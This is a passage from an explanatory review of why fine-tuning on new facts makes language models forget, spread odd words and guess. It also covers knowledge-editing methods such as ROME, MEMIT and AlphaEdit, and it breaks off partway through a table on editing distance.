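To test whether changes in attention contributed to the mistakes, the researchers penalised changes in the attention layers' output during training. This considerably reduced the damage to both the affected attribute and the real facts, even though attention to the subjects' names in the real facts fell further than it did without the penalty. The experiment is evidence that the attention layers contribute to the mistakes, but it does not show that reduced attention to the names causes them.

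A further experiment suggests that damage spreads between questions with similar wording. The original task might ask whether someone's birth year is an odd number. One variant asked whether it is even, which changes the meaning but hardly any of the words. Another asked about odd years in completely different words. After training on unknown facts in the original task, performance fell by these amounts, averaged over 12 tasks:

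| Test questions | Share of words in common with the training task | Drop in performance |
|---|---|---|
| Original task | 1.00 | 25.6% |
| Similar words, same meaning | 0.97 | 18.8% |
| Similar words, different meaning | 0.89 | 16.6% |
| Different words, same meaning | 0.62 | 6.7% |
| Different words, different meaning | 0.52 | 5.9% |

Meaning made little difference once the wording had changed. This fits the results for Bergadena, which resembled real places only in parts of its name.

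The two accounts describe different stages of recall. The attention account describes how information about the subject reaches the point where the model produces its answer, and the associative memory account describes what the model then retrieves. The two mechanisms could also reinforce each other. If less of the name and more of the shared wording gets through, the keys for different people overlap more.

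But weaker attention alone cannot easily explain the experiment with invented places. The names and the codes appeared in exactly the same question, so if unknown facts caused forgetting through shared wording, the codes should have caused much more forgetting than they did. Kaplan and colleagues also found that training only the feed-forward layers caused almost as much forgetting as training the whole model. Attention can still shift then, because the attention layers receive different inputs, but forgetting does not require their weights to change.

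The evidence from that experiment therefore favors interference between overlapping keys as the main cause. The work on invented people suggests that the overlap may involve the whole question as well as the name. Everyone in that work had the same kind of invented name, so it does not show how much of the damage came from the names.

### Similar subjects with different answers

Overlap with the salmon and the sunfish helped McClelland's small network learn about the trout quickly, with almost no damage to what it already knew. In schema theory, such resemblance is an advantage, but it harmed the model's knowledge of real cities that resembled Bergadena.

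The two cases differ because whatever the network learned about the trout was also true of the fish it resembled, while Bergadena's country was random and usually wrong for the real places Bergadena resembled.

The toy example shows the same contrast. If Bergadena were in Italy, the model would already have been more likely to give the right answer because of Milan. The training step would be smaller, and it would raise Milan's score for Italy. The overlap is 0.8 in both cases, so whether the step strengthens or weakens the old answer depends on whether the new answer agrees with it.

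Kaplan and colleagues did not test answers that agree with what the model has already learned. Their comparison of real, invented and coded countries changed the kind of label the model had to produce, but the labels were always arbitrary. If this explanation is right, training on invented towns with Italian-sounding names should do less damage when the towns are placed in Italy than when their countries are shuffled. A place's name is often a clue to its location, so random countries may exaggerate the harm from new facts about places. Names are little help in predicting facts such as birth dates, so the experiment may be more realistic for those.

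A theoretical analysis supports treating subjects and answers separately. Hiratani (2024), in *Disentangling and mitigating the impact of task similarity for continual learning*, analysed a linear network that learns partly similar tasks, distinguishing the similarity of the input features from the similarity of the readout, which turns those features into answers. When the features were similar but the readouts were not, the old task helped little with the new one, and the network forgot the old task badly. Different features with similar readouts did relatively little harm. Bergadena is an example of similar features with different readouts, while for the trout both were similar.

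Answers that are nearly the same may still cause forgetting. *Continual Learning in the Teacher-Student Setup* (2021) also varied the two kinds of similarity in small networks. With one kind held fixed, forgetting was usually worst when the other was intermediate, and high readout similarity could make networks forget faster. *Putting a Face to Forgetting* (2026) lists several studies that found the greatest interference at intermediate similarity. A network that treats two tasks as the same loses nothing if they are the same, but it makes mistakes wherever they differ.

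### When similarity helps people

The psychologist Charles Osgood proposed in 1949 that similarity could either help or harm memory, depending on which parts of two associations were similar. *Semantic relatedness retroactively boosts memory and promotes memory interdependence across episodes* (Antony, Romero and colleagues, 2022) tested this with 1,000 people in five experiments. Participants first learned 45 pairs of unrelated words, such as sick–push. They then learned a second list, in which some pairs had a new second word (sick–shove), some a new first word (ill–push) and some two new words (ill–shove). Other pairs did not reappear and served as a comparison.

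In one experiment, people learned pairs of words, then learned the same first words with new second words, which ranged from unrelated to closely related to the original second words. Five minutes later, people remembered the original pairs worse if the new second words were unrelated, but this harm disappeared as the words became more closely related. After 48 hours, unrelated words no longer did any harm, and related words improved memory of the original pairs. There was no interference at either delay in experiments that used only related words.

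In these word pairs, the first word corresponds to the subject and the second to the answer. When the subject is the same, memory suffers if the answers are unrelated, as the explanation of the Bergadena results would predict. When people learned a new first word for the same answer, their memory of the original pair did not suffer, and in most of the experiments they remembered it better. A companion study, *Semantic relatedness proactively benefits learning, memory, and interdependence across episodes*, tested how earlier learning affects later memories and also largely supported Osgood's ideas.

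But similarity may help people by prompting them to rehearse what they already know. Antony and colleagues think that "sick–shove" reminds learners of "sick–push", so the learners rehearse the old pair while studying the new one. The more closely the words are related, the more likely this is. In ordinary fine-tuning, a model is trained only on the new example, and nothing prompts it to practise the old fact.

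*Humans and neural networks show similar patterns of transfer and interference* (Holton, Braun et al., 2025) compared people and networks on the same task. The 305 people in the analysis learned where imaginary plants grow on a circular map in summer and in winter. A rule connected the two seasons, for example that every plant moves 120° clockwise in winter. Participants then learned about six new plants, without being told that the rule might have changed. The rule stayed the same for one group, shifted by 30° for another, and shifted by 180° for a third. Finally, the researchers tested everyone on the original plants.

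People learned the winter locations of the new plants most easily when the rule stayed the same or changed only slightly. But after a slight change, they were more likely to apply the new rule to the original plants. After a change of 180°, they had to learn the new rule from scratch and mostly kept the old one. Small linear networks trained on the same sequences showed a more extreme version of this pattern, applying the new rule to the original plants after the slight change and showing no interference after the large one.

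The researchers could see why by looking inside the networks. When the rules were the same or similar, a network used the same internal patterns for both sets of plants. When the rules were very different, it developed a separate set of patterns at right angles to the first. Learning this way took longer but left the old knowledge intact.

The new plants' inputs did not overlap with those of the old plants. Any overlap inside the network arose during training, because the old and new rules were similar enough for the network to reuse what it had learned. A new rule that was 30° off from the old one did more damage than one that was 180° off because it was close enough for this reuse. Key overlap between two names is therefore not always fixed, and similar answers can help create it.

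After the slight change, almost half of the people used the new rule for the old plants. Holton and colleagues call them "lumpers", and call the others, who went back to the old rule, "splitters". Lumpers were better at applying the rule to a plant whose winter location they had never seen, with an accuracy score of 0.81 compared with 0.69. Splitters were better at remembering each plant's summer location, which they could not work out from a rule, and when they had first seen the plant.

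The researchers reproduced much of this difference by changing the size of a network's starting weights. Networks with small starting weights behaved like lumpers, while those with large ones kept the two sets of plants more separate and forgot less. A learner can therefore avoid interference between similar tasks, but in these experiments the learners that did so generalised less well.

*The effects of task similarity during representation learning* (Menghi, Johnston et al., 2025) found that similarity between two tasks made learning harder from the start. The study analysed the results of 54 people who predicted whether two imaginary seeds would grow. One seed's growth depended on the amounts of sun and water, and the other's on its position on the screen. Participants saw both kinds of information every time and had to ignore the irrelevant kind. The two tasks, one for each seed, alternated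 throughout training. For half the participants, the same hidden rule connected the features to the outcome in both tasks, which the researchers expected to help.

Instead, the group with a shared rule did worse during training, with 60% correct compared with 67% in the other group. Recordings of brain activity suggested that these participants initially represented the two tasks similarly and gradually separated them with practice. The difference in accuracy later shrank and was no longer statistically significant.

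Menghi and colleagues found the same pattern in neural networks when the features of the two tasks partly overlapped. If the features did not overlap, sharing a rule made no difference. If they were identical, the networks learned much faster with a shared rule because they could treat the two tasks as one. Partial overlap was harmful because the networks had to learn to keep the tasks apart, which a shared rule slowed.

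This study measured how well people learned two tasks at once, while Holton and colleagues measured how much worse people got at an old task after learning a new one. The researchers think the different training schedules may explain why a shared rule helped in one study and hurt in the other. People who learn one task thoroughly before starting the next can reuse what they know, whereas people who learn both together must also work out which information belongs to which task.

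## How new facts lead models to invent answers

Learning new facts can cause a model to give false answers even when it has forgotten nothing. A newly learned word can appear in answers where it does not belong, and training a model on answers it has no way of knowing can teach it to guess.

### Facts that spread

In *How new data permeates LLM knowledge and how to dilute it*, Chen Sun and colleagues at Google DeepMind studied misplaced facts by training models on one strange text at a time. One text, mostly about hurricanes, ended with the claim that people associate joy with the colour vermilion. After learning it, a model also began to describe sand, polluted water and human skin as vermilion. The researchers call this priming, a term from psychology for how one experience affects the response to a later one.

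The Outlandish dataset has 1,320 texts, most of them written by the language model Gemini 1.5 Pro. Each text leads up to one of 12 keywords: three colours, three places, three jobs and three foods. The 110 texts for each keyword range from plain true statements through exaggerated stories and false claims to randomly shuffled words.

The priming score compares how likely the model is to produce the keyword before and after training:

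*S* = average of *P*_after(keyword | prompt) / *P*_before(keyword | prompt)

The average covers prompts that share the keyword's theme but are unrelated to the text, such as "The color of polluted water is". A score of 1 means no change. If the probability of "vermilion" rose from 0.0001 to 0.01 on every such prompt, the score would be 100.

In each run, a model trained on a single Outlandish text mixed into ordinary training material, then answered the test prompts. The researchers compared eight properties of the texts that they could measure before training, including length and readability. The best predictor of priming was the probability the model assigned to the keyword in its context. Priming tended to occur when that probability was below about one in a thousand, and there was very little when it was higher. The pattern appeared in the PaLM 2, Gemma and Llama model families.

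A ratio can exaggerate changes in rare words, because a word whose probability starts near zero has more room to grow. But this can't explain the whole pattern, because the relation also held among the 110 texts for a single keyword, where the test prompts and starting probabilities were the same. Sun and colleagues also rewrote some texts to make the keyword less surprising, which reduced the median priming score by 50 to 75%, depending on the model. This suggests the surprise itself contributes to the spread.

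The relation was already clear after the model had seen the text only three times, with one batch in every 20 containing it. The spread was mostly limited to the keyword's own theme, so learning about vermilion affected answers about countries or jobs much less than answers about colors. When a model learned two texts with different themes at once, each spread about as much as it would have alone.

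The associative memory used to explain forgetting may also explain priming. Training on "joy is vermilion" raises the score of "vermilion" for every prompt whose internal pattern overlaps with the new one, including prompts about the colour of sand. The lower the word's starting probability, the more its score has to rise before the model has learned the text. A word that starts at one in 100,000 must become about 100,000 times more likely to be nearly certain, compared with about ten times for a word that starts at one in ten. A larger rise would also increase the word's score more on the overlapping prompts.

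If that were the full explanation, memorisation and priming should increase together during training. They did in PaLM 2 over the first five training steps, but not in Llama or Gemma. The researchers say they still do not know the mechanism.

### Surprise and prior knowledge

Of the measures in these language-model studies, the probability of the keyword before training comes closest to measuring surprise relative to prior knowledge. It shows how strongly the model expects the keyword, based on everything it has learned and the preceding words. SLiCK, the method Gekhman and colleagues used to find unknown facts, records how often a model gives the right answer. It does not distinguish a fact the model nearly got right from one whose answer it would never have produced.

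However, a low probability can have several causes. The claim in one of the Outlandish texts that ripe bananas are vermilion conflicts with what the model has learned. Shuffling a text's words makes any keyword improbable without contradicting anything. A new fact can also be improbable simply because many answers are possible. If a model had no information about where Bergadena was and assigned equal probability to 200 countries, Greece would get a probability of 0.005. That is above the threshold, so a fact can be new to a model without being very surprising by this measure. The priming results therefore do not show whether a fact spreads more when it contradicts existing knowledge than when it is merely unexpected.

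Sun and colleagues compare their finding with what happens in the brain, where surprise triggers the hippocampus to store new memories. Surprise makes new information more influential in both cases, but in SLIMM the hippocampus stores a surprising event separately from general knowledge, while in the language models the surprising word leaked into that knowledge.

The researchers also tried putting each text in the prompt instead of training on it. They told the model to accept the text as true and said that many strange consequences followed from it, which might have encouraged spreading. The link between surprise and priming was still much weaker than after training, though it remained visible for some keywords, such as "electrician". This fits the idea that the prompt can do part of the hippocampus's job by keeping a strange fact out of the weights.

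### Learning to guess

Developers often fine-tune a model on detailed answers without checking whether it knows the details. In *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024) proposed that a model learns from unfamiliar examples how to respond when it does not know the answer.

A pretrained model can learn familiar examples by using associations it already has. For unfamiliar ones it lacks those associations, but it can still reduce its training error by learning what the answers are usually like. Kang and colleagues call the best answer of this kind an intelligent "blind guess":

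*P*_unf = the distribution *P* that minimises Σ *L*(*P*, *s*ᵢ)

The sum covers the unfamiliar training examples, *s*ᵢ is the target answer or reward for example *i*, and *L* is the training error. *P* doesn't depend on the question. In supervised fine-tuning, the best blind guess matches how often each answer occurs among the unfamiliar examples. According to the hypothesis, the model later gives this guess for any unfamiliar question.

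The researchers tested this on Llama 2 7B with MMLU, a multiple-choice exam with options A to D. They measured how familiar each question was to the pretrained model, then fine-tuned one model on examples whose correct answers were spread evenly over the four letters. They fine-tuned another on examples where the correct answers to familiar questions were still evenly spread, but those to unfamiliar questions were half B and half C.

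Both models favoured the right letter on familiar test questions. As the questions became less familiar, the first model moved towards giving all four letters equal probability, while the second moved towards an even split between B and C. The models' training differed only in the unfamiliar examples, so those examples must have determined how the models guessed.

The researchers trained three models on TriviaQA, a set of short factual questions, and varied whether the training answers admitted ignorance. The first model, trained on the true answer to every question, gave more false answers as the test questions became less familiar. The second, trained to answer "I don't know" to unfamiliar questions, increasingly gave that response instead. The third was trained on "I don't know" just as often, but its use did not depend on whether the question was familiar. This model admitted ignorance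 at about the same rate whether or not it was likely to know the answer. Training examples that admit ignorance therefore have to match what the particular model does not know.

Reinforcement learning, which trains a model with rewards instead of example answers, had a similar effect. Correct answers scored 2 points and wrong answers scored −3. The model guessed at random on unfamiliar questions when declining to answer also scored −3, but it increasingly declined when declining scored 0. A random guess among four options is right a quarter of the time, so it scores −1.75 on average, which is better than −3 but worse than 0.

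The problem can also affect the reward models that score answers during such training. Kang and colleagues trained reward models to predict whether an answer was correct. When all the unfamiliar examples in the training data had correct answers, the reward model tended to rate any answer to an unfamiliar question as correct. Such a reward model could reward invented answers to the questions that the model being trained is least able to answer correctly.

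The blind guess resembles the plateau that Zucchet and colleagues saw when a small model had learned which birthplaces and employers were common but not which person each belonged to. Kang and colleagues, by contrast, tested fine-tuned models on new unfamiliar questions, and could change the result by changing the training answers.

This kind of guessing is also easy to miss. Gekhman and colleagues scored a model by how many test questions it answered correctly, so an invented answer scored zero, the same as "I don't know". Their test could detect lost knowledge, but not an increase in guessing about things the model never knew. Kaplan's comparison of names and codes is evidence against guessing as the main cause of forgetting, but it did not test questions the model had never been able to answer.

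### Guessing starts in pretraining

Fine-tuning can encourage a model to guess, but there is a strong argument that guessing starts in pretraining. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to respond only if it knew. It gave three different wrong dates in three attempts.

The same group's later paper, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026), gives a mathematical reason to expect this even from a model trained only on true statements. The idea is to use the model as a classifier. The test is an even mix of valid statements and random but plausible errors, and the classifier accepts a statement as valid if the language model gives it a high enough probability. Kalai and colleagues proved that

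error rate ≥ 2 × misclassification rate − |*V*|/|*E*| − δ

The error rate is the share of the model's generated statements that are false. |*V*| and |*E*| are the numbers of valid statements and plausible errors, so their ratio is small when plausible errors far outnumber valid statements. δ measures miscalibration, here the difference between the total probability the model gives to the statements it accepts and how often they occur. Pretraining pushes δ towards zero because a model can improve its predictions by correcting this mismatch.

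A good model rarely makes spelling mistakes because spelling follows patterns that let it tell valid spellings from errors. Birthdays follow no pattern, so if a person is not in the training data, no classifier can tell the one right date from the 364 wrong ones. The details about the sparrowhawk were arbitrary in the same way.

For such arbitrary facts, Kalai and colleagues give a rule of thumb that estimates a pretrained model's minimum error rate from the share of facts that appear exactly once in the training data. If 20% of birthdays appear exactly once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The rule uses Alan Turing's method, which uses the number of things seen only once to help estimate how many remain unseen. The full theorem subtracts correction terms, which lower the minimum to about 18% for a perfectly calibrated model with 100 million training examples.

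The rule does not explain every invented fact. Models have often invented references, even though the titles of books and articles usually appear many times, on web pages, in CVs and in other publications. Kalai and colleagues suggest that a neural network may be a worse way to store such titles than a database.

The theorem also doesn't make guessing inevitable in a finished model. A model that answered only the questions it had answers to, and otherwise said "I don't know", would make no errors. It would just imitate ordinary text poorly, whereas pretraining rewards close imitation.

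### How tests reward guessing

Post-training can teach a model to admit ignorance, but developers choose between models partly by their scores on standard tests. Most of these tests give a point for a correct answer and nothing for any other response, so guessing scores better on average than saying "I don't know". Of the ten widely used tests that Kalai and colleagues examined, only WildBench gave any credit for expressing uncertainty.

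Penalizing wrong answers changes the incentive to guess. If a right answer earns one point, a wrong answer loses *L* points and declining scores zero, guessing raises the expected score only when the chance of being right is greater than *L*/(1 + *L*). This threshold is 50% for a penalty of 1 and 90% for a penalty of 9.

In the 2026 paper, Kalai and colleagues gave four leading models of the time 4,326 questions from SimpleQA, a test of short facts. They also tried a simple check, in which a model answered each question twice and declined if it judged the two answers inconsistent. The rates below follow from the published scores with and without a penalty:

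| Model | Correct | Wrong | Declined | Correct with check | Wrong with check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 28% | 1% | 61% | 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 44% | 7% | 42% | 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 47% | 4% | 36% | 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 30% | 33% | 34% | 20% |

The check prevented many wrong answers but also some right ones. Every model scores lower with the check on a test that counts only correct answers, so a developer who wants a higher leaderboard rank has a reason to leave it out.

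Kalai and colleagues propose stating the scoring rule in the question itself. When they did this, the models declined more often as the penalty for errors rose, which suggests that they had some usable information about their own uncertainty. But they were still overconfident. With penalties of 3 or 9 and no consistency check, all four models scored below zero, so they would have done better by declining every question.

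More recent models still vary widely in how often they give a wrong answer instead of declining when they cannot answer correctly. AA-Omniscience, a test by the independent firm Artificial Analysis, measures this rate. For three models available in spring 2026, the website Live in the Future lists rates of 86% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, 50% for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and 36% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7.

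These rates are shares of the questions a model failed to answer correctly, so they can be high even when most of its answers are right. GPT-5.5, for example, answered 57% of the questions correctly. Its rate of 86% means it answered about 37% of all the questions incorrectly and declined to answer about 6%.

None of these comparisons isolates the effect of fine-tuning on new facts, because the models also differ in their pretraining, their post-training and how much effort they put into each question. But the rate for Claude Opus 4.7 shows that a leading model does not have to guess most of the time when it lacks an answer.

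### Signals that hold back an answer

To decline to answer at the right times, a model needs some internal signal that it lacks the answer. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) found such signals in Google's Gemma 2 models. They used sparse autoencoders, which break a network's internal activity into many features, and looked for features that were active on names the model could recall facts about or on names it could not.

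A basketball player, film, city or song counted as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got them all wrong. Some features in the model's middle layers distinguished known from unknown names across all four categories. For example, one was active on "LeBron James" and another on the invented name "Wilson Brown". Small changes to a familiar name, such as changing the Beatles song "Yellow Submarine" to "Turquoise Submarine", were enough to switch which feature was active.

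The features also affect the model's behavior. When the researchers strengthened the unknown-name feature in the smaller Gemma chat model, it declined to answer nearly all of 100 questions about unknown names, and it could also decline a question about a famous basketball player. Strengthening the known-name feature made it invent details about Wilson Brown, whom it otherwise declined to discuss. The effects were weaker in a larger Gemma model and in Llama 3.1 8B.

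The researchers found these features in the pretrained model, which had not yet been trained as a chat assistant. Fine-tuning therefore seems to have taught the model to use an existing signal to decide when to decline to answer.

Anthropic researchers traced a similar mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku, in work published on their Transformer Circuits Thread in 2025. They gave the model an unfinished sentence about the sport played by Michael Batkin, an unknown name, and it filled in pickleball. When a user asked the same question in a chat, the model apologised and said it could not find a record of him.

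In a chat, features associated with being unable to answer are active by default. A familiar name such as Michael Jordan activates other features that suppress these defaults, and the model answers. When researchers artificially activated these known-name features for Batkin, the model named an apparently random sport, sometimes chess.

The mechanism can fail when the model recognises a name but has not learned the answer. When asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, Haiku named a famous paper on image recognition that he did not write. The known-name features were weakly active, and suppressing them eventually made the model decline to answer. But the interventions had to be much stronger than the model's normal activity. Strengthening the unknown-name features was also not enough to make it decline the question about Jordan. The researchers conclude that they have found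 only part of the mechanism.

The Karpathy example suggests a risk in teaching a model isolated facts. Training on "Bergadena is in Greece" might make the name familiar enough that the model answers questions about Bergadena's population or mayor, which it has never learned, though neither group tested this.

Indirect evidence suggests that fine-tuning could disturb these signals. Ferrando and colleagues found that the unknown-name features weaken the attention that normally carries facts about a name to the position where the model answers. Dang and colleagues saw attention to people's names weaken after fine-tuning on unknown facts. Perhaps such training makes known names look less familiar to the model. A model that tends to decline might then refuse more often, but every example in Dang's training required an answer, so the model would have had to answer anyway. Dang and colleagues measured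 attention but not the features. A direct test would track both during fine-tuning.

### How far the comparison with confabulation goes

People who confabulate and models that guess both fill gaps with something typical. Haiku linked Karpathy to a well-known paper in his field, much as Henry's explanation of his four children fitted his false belief about his marriage. People with healthy brains also fill gaps this way, as when they remember books in an office that had none.

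Language models invent answers for a different reason than patients with clinical confabulation, which researchers usually attribute to a damaged check on what comes to mind. A pretrained model has internal signals about which names are familiar, but ordinary text prediction doesn't require it to withhold an answer. Post-training has to create the check by connecting those signals to withholding. The Karpathy error is closer to the clinical case because a check was already in place and let a wrong answer through, though that check was undamaged.

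Some invented answers are unstable, which is another reason for caution. The three birthdays DeepSeek gave fit the narrower sense of "confabulation", an arbitrary answer that varies between runs. But a guess can also be stable, for example when training teaches a model that unfamiliar questions usually have the same answer.

The term fits the spread of new facts least well, because it implies filling a gap with something typical. A model that describes sand as vermilion had already learned a typical colour for sand, but training on an unrelated text made an unusual one more likely.

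## Replacing a fact the model already holds

To correct a fact, developers have to overwrite what the model has already learned. Ordinary fine-tuning adjusts weights throughout the network, so it cannot confine the change to one fact. Knowledge editing began as an attempt to find where a network recalls a fact and change only that part.

### Rewriting one entry

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, first looked for that place in GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion weights. They gave the model a sentence such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", which it completes with "Seattle", and recorded its internal activity. They then added noise to the words "Space Needle", which usually stopped the model from giving the right answer. They repeated the noisy run but restored the original activity at a single point in the network, and measured how much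 of the probability of "Seattle" came back.

Across 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring the activity in the 15th layer at the last token of the subject's name recovered 8.7 of those points. At that position, the feed-forward layers mattered much more than the attention layers. The researchers concluded that feed-forward layers in the middle of the network recall facts about a subject as the model reads the end of its name.

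Their editing method, ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), treats one of these layers as a key-value store, much like the associative memory that Kaplan and colleagues later used to explain forgetting. The layer's weights *W* turn a subject's key *k* into a value *v*, a list of numbers that represents what the layer recalls about the subject. ROME replaces *W* with

*Ŵ* = *W* + (*v*\* − *Wk*\*)(*C*⁻¹*k*\*)ᵀ / ((*C*⁻¹*k*\*)ᵀ*k*\*)

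Here *k*\* is the key of the subject to edit, *v*\* is the value the layer should return for it, and *Wk*\* is the value it returns now. *C* summarises how keys are distributed in general, which the researchers estimated from Wikipedia text. The added part is a rank-one matrix, made by multiplying each number in one list by each number in another.

Moving the Space Needle to Paris takes three steps:

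1. The program runs the model on short random texts that each end in "Space Needle" and averages the layer's activity at the last token. This average is the key.
2. It searches for a value that makes the model answer "Paris" when substituted for the layer's output. A penalty discourages values that change how the model continues "Space Needle is a", so that the model still treats it as a tower.
3. It applies the formula once. The layer now returns exactly the new value for the Space Needle's key.

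The formula also determines what happens to everything else in the layer. For another subject with key *k*, the returned value changes by

(*v*\* − *Wk*\*) × (*C*⁻¹*k*\*)ᵀ*k* / ((*C*⁻¹*k*\*)ᵀ*k*\*)

The side effect therefore depends on how much the keys overlap, but *C* discounts whatever most keys have in common. Suppose a layer held only two keys, (3, 1) for the Space Needle and (3, −1) for the Eiffel Tower. Their cosine is 0.8, so an update that ignored *C* would shift the Eiffel Tower's value 80% as far as the Space Needle's. Using *C* reduces the weight of the shared first number enough to make the weighted overlap zero, so the Eiffel Tower's value does not move. A real layer stores more facts than its keys have dimensions, so *C* only partially protects the other facts.

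*Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) found that tracing a fact to a layer was a poor guide to which layer was best to edit. A successful edit therefore does not prove that the model kept the fact in the edited layer.

### How researchers score an edit

Researchers score an edit by asking the model for the new fact, in the original wording and in paraphrases, and by asking about similar subjects whose answers should stay the same. If an edit changes Michael Jordan's sport to baseball, the model's answer for Kobe Bryant should still be basketball. Many tests use false facts from the CounterFact dataset, because a model is unlikely to have learned them beforehand.

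ROME inserts one fact at a time. Its successor, MEMIT, which Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022) described in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, inserts thousands at once by adding

Δ = *RK*₁ᵀ(*C*₀ + *K*₁*K*₁ᵀ)⁻¹

to a layer's weights. *K*₁ contains the keys of all the new facts, and *R* contains the differences between the values the layer should return for them and those it returns now. *C*₀ summarises the old keys, multiplied by a number that sets how strongly to protect old facts. ROME forces the new entry to be exact, whereas MEMIT looks for the best compromise between old and new entries. It also spreads the change over several layers, six of them in GPT-J.

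The researchers inserted 10,000 true facts into GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights, and measured its accuracy:

| Method | New facts | New facts, rephrased | Unrelated facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| No editing | 26.4% | 25.8% | 27.0% |
| Fine-tuning | 69.6% | 64.8% | 24.1% |
| ROME, one fact at a time | 21.0% | 19.6% | 0.9% |
| MEMIT | 96.7% | 89.7% | 26.6% |

Before editing, GPT-J could answer only 27% of the unrelated questions, and it could still answer nearly as many after editing with MEMIT. After 10,000 ROME edits in a row, it could answer almost none of them and had also lost most of the edits.

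MEMIT did well when all the facts arrived together, but real corrections arrive over months or years. *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024) tested MEMIT by editing GPT-J one fact at a time, using 2,000 examples from CounterFact. Accuracy on neighbouring facts declined continuously, as it did with ROME. The model lost just over a third as many earlier edits with MEMIT as with ROME, but with both methods the gradual decline was eventually followed by sudden, catastrophic forgetting.

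### Facts that should change too

If the Space Needle were in Paris, it would also be in France, and visitors would pay in euros. Cohen and colleagues (2023) studied such "ripple effects" of editing a fact. *Representation Shattering in Transformers* (Nishi, Ramesh and colleagues, 2024) cites this work as showing that an edit can leave a model with an incoherent picture of the world.

The blog post *But is it really in Rome?* describes a ROME edit that placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome. The edited model wrote fluently about the tower's Roman surroundings, but only if the prompt named the Eiffel Tower. When asked for the famous tower in Rome, it started writing about the Colosseum. ROME had changed what one layer returned for one key, and a prompt without the name never produced that key.

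The implications of an edit are not always clear. Nishi and colleagues imagine changing the winner of basketball's 1998 Most Valuable Player award from Michael Jordan to Reggie Miller. The edit does not specify whether Jordan's team would still have reached the finals that year. A person who learned that the record was wrong would look for the explanation that required the fewest other changes, but an editing formula has no step for doing this.

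### Newer methods and their critics

*AlphaEdit* (2024) tries to prevent side effects by restricting the directions in which an edit can change the weights. It multiplies the update Δ by a projection *P*, chosen so that *PK*₀ = 0, where *K*₀ contains the keys of the facts to preserve. Then

(*W* + Δ*P*)*K*₀ = *WK*₀

so the layer returns exactly what it did before for every preserved key. The allowed directions, which are at right angles to all those keys, make up their null space. The method also includes a term that protects earlier edits. *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"* (2026) summarises the original results, in which adding the projection improved on MEMIT in three models, including over several thousand successive edits.

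But AlphaEdit's guarantee holds only if the preserved keys leave some directions unused. In the example with two keys, (3, 1) and (3, −1), only the zero vector is at right angles to both, so no edit would be possible. *BetaEdit* (2026) points out that real layers are usually like this. The preserved keys together use every direction at least slightly, so AlphaEdit has to make its edits in directions they use very little, and each edit also affects old knowledge.

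*BetaEdit* measured this leakage in Llama 3 8B. It grew as edits accumulated and often exceeded the leakage from MEMIT, which does not guarantee perfect preservation. The leaks could explain why models still break down after long series of edits. According to *FedAlphaEdit* (2026), further methods had extended the approach by October 2026, including EvoEdit, which updates the null space as edits accumulate, and LOKI, which is designed for lifelong editing. These methods still rely on an approximate null space.

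### Does contradiction cause the damage?

Most tests of editing replace an existing answer, so they cannot show whether the contradiction itself does harm. Clemente and colleagues compared teaching GPT-2 and GPT-J novel facts with teaching them facts that contradict what they already hold. In the main experiment, they taught the smallest GPT-2 model 2,000 facts and then 1,000 novel ones. Accuracy on the first 2,000 facts fell to about 93% with ordinary fine-tuning, but stayed above 98% when they changed only neurons that earlier training had used little.

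For the second part, they took a model that had learned all 3,000 facts and taught it statements that contradicted some or all of the last 1,000. They then tested the first 2,000, which had nothing to do with the changes. The table shows the share of conflicting facts the model learned, followed by the share of unrelated facts it kept:

| Method | 10 conflicting facts | 100 conflicting facts | 1,000 conflicting facts |
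|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 100% learned, 11% kept | 100% learned, 24% kept | 99% learned, 18% kept |
| ROME | 24% learned, 89% kept | 30% learned, 43% kept | 16% learned, 15% kept |
| MEMIT | 0% learned, 96% kept | 0% learned, 98% kept | 20% learned, 61% kept |

MEMIT kept the most old knowledge, but mainly because it inserted almost none of the new facts. Its success rate was far below the 96.7% it reached on GPT-J, probably because the model and settings were so different. Restricting fine-tuning to little-used neurons no longer helped much. After training on 1,000 conflicting facts, the model kept less than a quarter of the unrelated ones, whether fine-tuning could change 8,000 or 20,000 of those neurons.

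Contradiction may not explain the whole difference between 93% and 18%. The novel facts had invented subjects and often invented answers, whereas the conflicting facts concerned subjects the model had just learned about, so the two sets probably also differed in key overlap. The researchers also did not test 10 or 100 novel facts, so it is unclear how much damage such intensive training on a very small set does by itself.

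The models also needed twice as many epochs to learn conflicting facts as novel ones. In the associative memory, a single step on a conflicting fact is also somewhat larger, because it has to push down a confident old answer as well as raise the new one. If answers do not overlap, the first step is about 1.4 times as large as for a fact for which the model has no prior answer. The larger steps and extra epochs would increase the damage, but they do not obviously explain why most of the unrelated knowledge disappeared.

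Adding novel facts can also cause forgetting, as O'Neill and colleagues' experiment showed. The GPT-2 results are good evidence that replacing facts can be far more destructive than adding them, but they do not establish that contradiction is the cause. Clemente and colleagues also tracked only facts they had added by fine-tuning, which may be more fragile than those a model learns over long pretraining.

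### How far the new answer is from the old one

Some contradictions are more disruptive than others. Moving a meeting from Tuesday to Wednesday changes less than moving it to another year. To study this, Nishi and colleagues trained a small two-layer model on artificial facts about 2,048 numbered items, arranged in three different circular orders. Each fact stated which item was one to four places clockwise or anticlockwise from another in a particular circle.

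The model learned 94 to 99% of the facts and correctly inferred others that had been left out of its training. When the researchers plotted its internal patterns for the items, the patterns formed a ring. The model had learned something very like a schema, in which each item had a place.

The researchers then used ROME to replace correct answers with wrong ones that were one to four places away. They measured the damage to facts that the method was supposed to preserve, and how much the distances between the internal patterns changed:

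| Places between old and new answer | Loss of accuracy, in points | Distortion of internal patterns |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.9 | 1.8 |
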